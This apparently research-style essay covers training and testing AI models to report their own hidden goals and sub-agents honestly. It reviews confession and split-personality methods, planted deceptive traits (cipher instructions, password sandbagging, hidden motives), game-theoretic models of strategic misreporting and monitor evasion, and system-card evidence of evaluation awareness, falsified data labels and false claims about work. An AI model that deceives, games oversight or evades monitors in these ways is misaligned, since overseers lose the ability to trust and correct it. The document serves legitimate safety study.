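The test differs quite a bit from the overseer's question, because the secret objective was written in the model's instructions. The model admitted to the objective whether or not it had carried it out, so the admissions reflect what the model had read more than what drove its behaviour. Li and colleagues say the results may not extend to objectives learned in training, which a model might pursue without being able to describe them. Confessing also meant disobeying the instruction to keep the secret. When system instructions conflicted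 with a user's request, the model followed the system instructions 61% of the time after training, down from 72% before. Li and colleagues think this decline contributed to the confessions but probably wasn't the main cause.

### Separate confessions

In OpenAI's confessions method (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), the model gives its answer and then writes a separate confession. Its reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well it did the task, so a model that has cheated loses no task reward by admitting it. This description comes from *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that confessions missed little of the misbehaviour.

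But someone or something has to judge whether a confession is honest. If the judge sees only the text, the safest confession lists whatever the judge would notice anyway, so the model learns to simulate the judge's evaluation. Dietz and colleagues argue that this applies to self-report training in general. If someone who sees only a model's output could have written the training reports, the model most easily learns to predict what that person would write.

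One reply is that the habit of confessing may spread beyond what the judge can check, as it did in GPT-4.1, where it spread from school questions to secret objectives. An overseer can test this by giving the same text to an outside reviewer and counting the true admissions that the reviewer missed. If there are none, the confessions may only repeat what anyone could see in the text. A confession that a part wanted C would be hard to count, because neither the judge nor the reviewer knows whether it is true.

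### A second persona that audits the first

Dietz and colleagues try to include information in the training reports that an outside reviewer wouldn't have. They have a model do a task twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that encourage some misbehaviour, such as flattering the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sees both sets of instructions and both responses, then writes a review of each response as if it were the model. Each review ends in "pass" or "fail".

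The audited model learns to write such reviews through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the experimenters can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model does its ordinary work. Afterwards, the experimenters switch it on, insert a phrase that invites an honest review, and have the model comment on its response as a second persona, the reviewer. Training the reviewer therefore can't change how the model does its ordinary work, which partly avoids the danger that training the assistant's reports would alter the parts it reports on.

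The main test used a version of the model with the secret taste for chocolate, which other researchers had rebuilt on Llama-3.3-70B. Half of the responses showed one of its invented biases and half were clean:

| Reviewer | Biased responses flagged | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Audited model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Second persona, trained on ordinary Llama's responses | 96.6% | 95.3% |
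| Second persona, trained on the audited model's responses | 96.3% | 95.6% |

For the last row, Dietz and colleagues left out every training topic related to the hidden motive, so the persona had to apply what it had learned to a new kind of misbehaviour. Its reviews often named the invented bias, and many mentioned the invented Oxford study. On another model, Qwen3-14B, second personas were also more accurate than probes (90.6% against 81.0%) on topics that neither was trained on.

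These results are strong, but the comparison with ordinary Llama isn't quite fair because ordinary Llama had no training in writing reviews. Part of the gap may come from that training rather than from self-knowledge. Dietz and colleagues also trained each version only once and reported the best of several phrasings of the invitation.

It's also doubtful that the persona detects what happened during a particular response. In the versions above, the adapter is on while the model rereads the response, which changes the activations. When the experimenters kept the adapter off until the review began, so that the persona read the original activations, overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%. They suggest that the persona may need to adjust how the network reads the response. But the persona's knowledge of the biases could also lie mainly in the weights, as with the verbalizer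 in the earlier audit. The persona could often describe the biases even in an empty conversation, with no response to review.

The persona was very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent a made-up figure as false when writing it. If so, honesty training can't draw on the model's recognition that the figure is false. It would have the same problem with an outvoted part that the assistant doesn't represent as a part.

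### Comparing methods on five kinds of lie

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared many methods on Claude models in five situations:

| Situation | What the model does | Source of the dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Lies when its instructions give it a role that encourages lying | Instructions |
| Harmful intent | Gives wrong answers to people who seem to plan harm | Arose in the public model |
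| Password | Does maths badly unless the prompt contains a password | Planted |
| Secret instruction | Follows coded instructions but denies knowing of any | Planted |
| Hidden goal | Serves the motive behind the chocolate recipes but denies it | Planted |

The methods couldn't use labelled examples from these situations, because an overseer wouldn't have them either. The models initially answered honestly 27% of the time on average. The best training method, which taught them to reply honestly to prompts that encourage deception, raised this to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%.

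Detecting lies was easier in one respect, since asking the model whether its own statement was true gave an AUROC of 0.82. Using a model with honesty training as the judge raised this only to 0.88. Both figures are for lies, which Wang and colleagues define as statements the model believes to be false. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore not flag a report in which the assistant makes up an outvoted sub-agent and believes its own account.

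Wang and colleagues found that more elaborate methods, such as truth probes, steering towards honesty and alternate honest personalities, did worse than simple prompting and training. This seems to conflict with the 96% accuracy of Split Personality Training, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Dietz and colleagues audited a Llama model with a single hidden motive, while Wang and colleagues averaged over five situations. For now, an overseer has good reason to try the simple methods first and to treat the 96% as a result about one test model.

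### Planted ground truth

Most of these tests rely on planted ground truth, a hidden trait that researchers put into a test model so that they can mark its reports right or wrong. One such trait is the secret instruction, which Wang and colleagues adapted from a 2025 study by Cywiński and colleagues of models with secret knowledge. Wang's team trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to obey instructions written in a cipher that shifts every letter 19 places along the alphabet. Given a coded instruction to arrange its answer as scrolling updates, the model did so, with a time stamp on each update. When a user asked what another coded line said, it replied that it wasn't aware of any secret instruction. The researchers know this denial is false because the model obeys coded instructions it has never seen before.

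Planting a trait tells researchers whether a report is false, but not always why. The knowledge that lets the model obey the cipher might never reach the process that answers questions about it. Wang and colleagues discuss a similar doubt about the model with the password, which may believe its wrong answers or be confused about them. They let the model write the user's next message after each solution, and this simulated user pointed out a mistake after 77% of wrong solutions but also after 40% of correct ones. Because objections were only about twice as likely after wrong solutions, they are fairly weak evidence that the model knew its answers were wrong. Honesty training and prompting also improved the model's maths, which is stronger evidence.

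It is not yet known whether a method that works on planted traits would also work on traits that arose unplanned, but there are some reasons to expect it. Training on school questions carried over to secret objectives, and the second persona caught a kind of misbehaviour left out of its training. The average improvements that Wang and colleagues report include the situation in which Claude tends to give wrong answers to people who seem to plan harm, a tendency that nobody planted. Plunkett and colleagues' models could also partly report preferences they had learned from choices alone, without any description of those preferences in their training.

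On the other hand, many planted traits come with a description. The model with the taste for chocolate learned about its biases from documents that explained them in plain English, so an honest persona only had to repeat what those documents said. A sub-agent that emerged gradually because it earned rewards might have no such description anywhere in the network, and it might be spread more widely through the weights than a trait added in a short final round of training. Researchers also choose traits they can think of and test for, which may make planted traits easier to report than the ones an overseer should worry about.

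The objections seem stronger for sub-agents than for simple preferences, because the assistant has to recognise a competing part as well as describe what that part favours. Planted traits may therefore be more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. If a method can't get a model to report a goal the model has read about in plain English, it probably won't reveal a goal that nobody has described. Even a method that passes this test might fail to reveal an undescribed goal.

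Planted cases can also lose their value as tests if trainers use all of them to teach the assistant. It may then learn to report whatever researchers tend to plant, which would be another form of evaluation simulation. Trainers could guard against this by keeping some kinds of planted part out of training, as Dietz and colleagues did with topics related to the hidden motive.

### Test models with several parts

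No published test model seems to have several planted sub-agents that compete over the same choices with known weights. The model with the taste for chocolate has dozens of habits but a single motive behind them. In the tests of self-report fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 had two objectives, but both were instructions it could read. Split Personality Training adds a second persona with its own aim to a network, but the personas take turns and never have to agree on an action. So nobody has yet measured whether honesty training helps a model report how many sub-agents it has, their goals and their relative weights.

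Researchers could use existing methods to build the test proposed earlier, which compares a model that has two planted goals with one that makes the same choices from a single goal. They could train one copy of a model to lean towards A and another to lean towards C, then average the two copies' scores for each token. The output would be a logarithmic pool with equal weights, and the researchers would know what each part favoured. For comparison, they could train a single network to imitate the pool's choices, although that network might develop two competing parts of its own.

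## Reports from a system with reasons to mislead

Honesty training may not be enough if the assistant has something to lose by telling the truth. If the overseer removes any part that wanted C, and something in the assistant would rather keep that part, the assistant has a reason to deny that the part exists.

A strategic reporter is a system that chooses its reports for their effect on the overseer. To do this, it needs:

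- **A preference about the overseer's beliefs.** It probably cares about them because of what the overseer will do next.
- **A model of the overseer.** It has to predict, at least roughly, how the overseer will react to each answer.
- **Control over its report.** It must be able to give different answers about the same internal state.

Current models have this kind of control when the question is about ordinary facts. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude answered some questions wrongly only when the user seemed to plan harm.

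A system doesn't need to know the truth to report strategically. An assistant that can't tell whether a part of it wanted C may still deny it, because a denial is safer whether or not it is true. A strategic reporter may also tell the truth if doing so has the effect it wants.

A confabulator gives a false account without aiming at any effect, and an evaluation simulator gives whatever answer its evaluator would mark as correct. The overseer can try to tell them apart by changing one thing at a time:

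| What the overseer changes | Confabulator | Evaluation simulator | Strategic reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence in the transcript | May tell a different story | Changes its answer if the evaluator would change their mind | Changes its answer if another would now work better |
| What will happen after each answer | Has no reason to change its answer | Has no reason to change its answer | May change its answer |

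For example, the overseer could tell one copy of the assistant that it will remove any part that wanted C, and tell another that it will give such a part more freedom. If the first copy denies having the part and the second admits to it, their answers probably depend on the consequences. But a change of framing can also shift the reports of a system that isn't strategic, so the overseer needs a control, such as making the same announcements about a different system. A strategic reporter that recognises the test can give the same answer in both cases. The categories also overlap, because a system that wants only good marks is both an evaluation simulator and a strategic reporter.

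### When a report costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it affects the sender and receiver only through what the receiver does in response. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

Here the sender is the assistant, and its private information is the weight $w$ of the part that wants C. The overseer starts out thinking that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After hearing the report, it settles on an estimate $a$. The two sides' losses are

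$$\text{overseer: }(w-a)^2,\qquad \text{assistant: }(w+b-a)^2$$

where $b$ is the assistant's bias. If $b$ is 0.1 and the true weight is 0.5, the assistant wants the overseer to believe 0.6, perhaps because the overseer gives more freedom to parts with more weight.

The overseer can't get exact reports from an assistant with this bias. If the overseer believed every number, the assistant would add 0.1 to the true weight. If the overseer learned to subtract 0.1, the assistant would add 0.2, and so on. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium a biased sender reveals only which of several intervals the value lies in.

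The boundaries between the intervals follow from the cases in which the assistant is indifferent between two messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, gives the resulting equation for this version of the model:

$$w_{n+1}=2w_n-w_{n-1}+4b$$

With two intervals, the range from 0 to 1 is split at $w_1=\tfrac12-2b$, which is 0.3 when the bias is 0.1. An overseer who hears "low" estimates 0.15, and one who hears "high" estimates 0.65. An assistant with a weight of exactly 0.3 wants the estimate to be 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers to say "low" if its weight is smaller and "high" if its weight is larger.

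The equation also makes each interval $4b$ wider than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, the second interval would be 0.4 wider than the first and the third 0.8 wider, so three intervals don't fit between 0 and 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two don't fit, and the report gives no information about the weight.

| Bias | Intervals | Boundaries | Overseer's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
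| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.29 |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

Reports of a low weight are more precise because they go against the assistant's bias. If the assistant instead wanted the part to look 0.1 weaker than it is, the boundary would be at 0.7, and reports of a high weight would be more precise.

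The table gives the best case, but there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the overseer ignores every report and the assistant therefore has no reason to make its reports informative. In this version of the model, both sides do better on average with more intervals, so the assistant also does worse when the overseer doesn't believe it. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that reports carry more information as the two sides' preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in their original proof that the interval equilibria exist, without changing the theorem.

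The model assumes that the overseer knows the size and direction of the bias, but a real overseer would have to guess both. It also assumes that the assistant knows the weight, which the experiments on introspection give little reason to expect.

### Questions that leave less room for bias

An overseer may learn more by asking for a comparison than by asking for a number. Wolitzky describes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which good sells, so it gains nothing by lying about which is better. Saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an assistant that is equally protective of all its parts might answer honestly when the overseer asks which of two parts had more weight.

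This honesty is fragile because the seller is indifferent between the two messages. Wolitzky points out that a slight preference of the seller's could determine which one it sends. An assistant that slightly preferred to draw attention to one part could name that part regardless of the weights.

The overseer might also question two copies of the assistant separately and respond to any disagreement in a way that both dislike. If such a response exists and the copies believe the overseer would use it, honest answers from both are an equilibrium. But the copies can also avoid disagreement by always giving the same stock answer.

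The overseer could also commit in advance to how it will respond to a report. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver does whatever seems best after hearing the message. According to Wolitzky, a receiver who can commit to a response beforehand can achieve more. For example, an overseer might promise never to remove a part that the assistant has admitted to. The assistant would then have less reason to hide the part, but the overseer might regret the promise if the part turned out to be dangerous.

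### Adding checks

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, a sender can withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever it says. An overseer with an imperfect check is somewhere in between.

Suppose the assistant gains $g$ from a successful lie. The overseer checks a report with probability $q$, and the check flags false reports at a rate $s$ and true reports at a rate $f$. A flagged report costs the assistant $L$, and the assistant keeps its gain from the lie even if the check flags it. On average, the truth then earns $-qfL$ and a lie earns $g-qsL$. The assistant prefers the truth, or is at least indifferent, when

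$$q(s-f)L\ \ge\ g$$

With $g=1$, $L=10$, $s=0.6$ and $f=0.1$, the overseer has to check at least 20% of reports. If the check gets worse at catching lies, the requirement rises quickly:

| Flags on false reports ($s$) | Flags on true reports ($f$) | Share of reports to check | Honest assistant's average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 100% | 1 |
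| 0.15 | 0.1 | 100%, with $L$ raised to 20 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | No share is enough | – |

If $s$ equals $f$, no penalty works, because it falls equally on true and false reports. An overseer who checks only the choices of two choice-equivalent assistants is in this situation, and the same report is always best for both assistants.

The last column matters because an honest assistant is also penalized when the check makes errors. When $s$ is 0.15, the honest assistant loses more on average than a successful lie is worth. If it could answer "I don't know" without penalty, it would probably do so.

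A flag also doesn't prove that a report is false. Suppose one report in ten is false, and a check flags 60% of false reports ($s=0.6$) and 10% of true ones ($f=0.1$). Out of every 100 reports, it will flag 6 false ones and 9 true ones on average. Penalizing flagged reports could still deter lying, even though most of the penalties would fall on true reports.

### Where the inequality can fail

Nobody has measured $s$ and $f$ for reports about sub-agents. The nearest figures are the average AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.88 for the lie detectors that Wang and colleagues tested. If the scores for lies and for honest statements followed two bell curves of equal width, and the overseer let the detectors wrongly flag 10% of honest statements, the detectors would catch about 50% and 65% of lies, which is close to the example above. But Wang and colleagues note that their models had learned to lie without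 learning to defend the lies in other contexts, such as when the model itself acts as the lie detector. A strategic reporter would have a reason to defend its lies, so $s$ could be much lower.

The gain from lying, $g$, may be too large to outweigh. If a part expects the overseer to remove it, $g$ might be 10 instead of 1. The penalty would then have to be at least 20, even if the overseer checked every report.

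The probability in the inequality is the chance of a check that the assistant expects when it answers. An overseer who checks 20% of reports at random meets the condition in the example. But if the assistant can recognise half of its conversations as ones that nobody will check, it has no reason to be honest in those. As with forecasts, the overseer should therefore choose which reports to check after receiving them, and keep checked conversations from looking different from unchecked ones.

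Training against a monitor can also make the monitor less reliable, so the overseer should keep some checks out of training and measure $s$ again afterwards.

The most doubtful premise is that the penalty reaches whatever caused the lie. The inequality treats the assistant as a single agent that makes one calculation. If only a share $r$ of the penalty reaches the part that controls the report, the condition becomes

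$$q(s-f)\,rL\ \ge\ g$$

With $r=0.1$ and the figures from the example, the left side is at most 0.5 even if the overseer checks everything, so the lying part would still gain by lying.

That share could easily be small or even negative. A penalty in training, like a reward, is hard to aim at one part, and it might weaken an honest part instead. If the overseer responds to a lie by taking away a tool, the part that loses it may have had nothing to do with the answer.

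### Which part answers

The part of the assistant with the most influence over its actions may not be the one that most influences what it says. So when the assistant answers "part of me wanted C, but the rest outvoted that part", the answer may not come from a single speaker that knows about the whole, even though the word "me" suggests it does.

Suppose the assistant has a cautious part and an adventurous part. Asked whether anything in it wanted C, the cautious part alone would say "no" with probability 0.9, and the adventurous part alone would say "yes" with probability 0.9. The answer comes from a logarithmic pool of the two:

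| Cautious part's weight in reports | Adventurous part's weight in reports | "No" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The parts can have the same weights in choosing between A, B and C in all three rows. An overseer who used the answer to measure how much each part influenced the choice would actually be measuring how much each part influenced the answer.

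An agent's report can mislead its overseer even without a lie. If a cautious sub-agent controls the report and has no access to what an adventurous sub-agent wants, it may honestly but wrongly deny that the agent has those wants. If it does have access, it may have its own reasons to misreport them. For instance, it could blame a rival for a bad decision to get the overseer to weaken that rival.

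To find out which part answers, the overseer would have to strengthen each candidate component separately and measure both the choices and the reports. A component that changes the report but not the choices is probably involved only in the answer. It could be a competing part or just the mechanism that turns internal states into words. Asking to speak to "the part that wanted C" would not show which part answers, because whatever controls the report can also imitate that part.

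### Why parts may misstate what they want

Sub-agents also have a reason to mislead one another, and the overseer may see only the result. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977), a voter manipulates a scheme by misrepresenting its preferences and getting a result it prefers to the one it would have gotten honestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had earlier proved, independently, that any scheme that picks one option from voters' rankings without using chance can be manipulated unless it has at most two possible outcomes or a dictator, a voter who always gets its favorite possible outcome.

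For example, an assistant might combine its parts' rankings by giving two points to each part's first choice and one to its second, then multiplying those points by the part's weight. One part has a weight of 0.55 and ranks the options A, B, C. The other has a weight of 0.45 and ranks them B, A, C.

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts report honestly | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0 | A |
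| The weaker part reports B, C, A | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 | B |

The weaker part gets its favourite option by falsely reporting that it prefers C to A. An overseer who read these internal reports would wrongly conclude that one part of the assistant preferred C to A, although both parts ranked C last.

A part can also exaggerate to move a logarithmic pool towards the option it favours. In the earlier example with equal weights, the part that favours C gave C a probability of 0.8, and the pool gave C about 0.42. If that part reported 0.98 instead and divided the rest equally between A and B, the pool would give C about 0.72.

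Gibbard also examined schemes that rely partly on chance. A scheme that nobody can manipulate must be a random mixture of schemes, in each of which either one voter alone affects the outcome or only two fixed options can win. One such scheme draws a single ballot at random and follows its first choice. This gives a part no reason to lie about its favourite, but also no reason to be honest about its other choices. Another draws two options at random and lets the majority decide between them, so a part can only lose by misstating how it ranks that pair. Gibbard calls these examples unattractive because they ignore most of what the voters said or leave out options at random. But they show that a coalition like those in Ngo's theory can have honest parts if its designer accepts worse decisions.

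The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it counts a scheme as open to manipulation if a part could gain by lying in even one situation. It also assumes that the parts could rank the options in any order. If the parts differed only in how much caution they wanted, and each liked an option less the further it was from that part's ideal level, the assistant could choose the median ideal level and no part would gain by lying.

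The theorem doesn't apply if a report has no effect on what happens. A sub-agent that reports to the overseer after a decision can't change that decision, but it may influence later ones if the overseer uses the report to decide which sub-agents to strengthen or remove. The more the overseer acts on these reports, the more reason sub-agents have to misstate their preferences.

### Evidence from current models

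GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, provides some of the most recent evidence that models reason about who is judging them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines "verbalized metagaming" as chain-of-thought reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of a test, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". Another model assigns both labels by reading the chain of thought, so they don't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

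Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest setting. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at high effort. Apollo therefore considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests to be weak evidence about the model's alignment.

OpenAI's own results suggest that awareness of tests doesn't explain all of Astra's good behaviour. OpenAI reran 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task on which either model had voiced awareness of a test. This comparison can't rule out awareness that the models didn't voice, which they may well have had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report unvoiced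 reasoning about grading in training transcripts of another model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Astra also has more control over what it writes while reasoning. Experimenters told models to follow rules in their chains of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought could lead it to write much less, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result. Checking the assistant's reports against its chain of thought will therefore probably become less dependable.

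OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitors have become less able to detect misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought. It adds that this finding rests largely on tests in which experimenters instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions overall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. So there is good evidence that Astra can vary what it reveals, but less evidence that it would try to mislead anyone without being told to.

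Some misreporting in Apollo's tests occurred without such instructions. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The earlier rate would have produced about 34, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. This is consistent with Astra choosing its labels partly for their consequences, though the explanation may also have made it more careful. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

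Models' misstatements about their own work have also become rarer, but they still occur. OpenAI selected coding tasks that tend to provoke false reports, such as claims to have run a check that the model never ran. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. An overseer can compare such reports with a log of the model's actions.

One of OpenAI's tests is more relevant to inner causes. A controlled change to the input of some health questions shifted Astra's answers. Its chain of thought often gave a reason that looked independent of the change, although its final answers acknowledged the change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Astra may have left the influence out of its reasoning on purpose, but a model unaware of the influence could have written the same reasoning.
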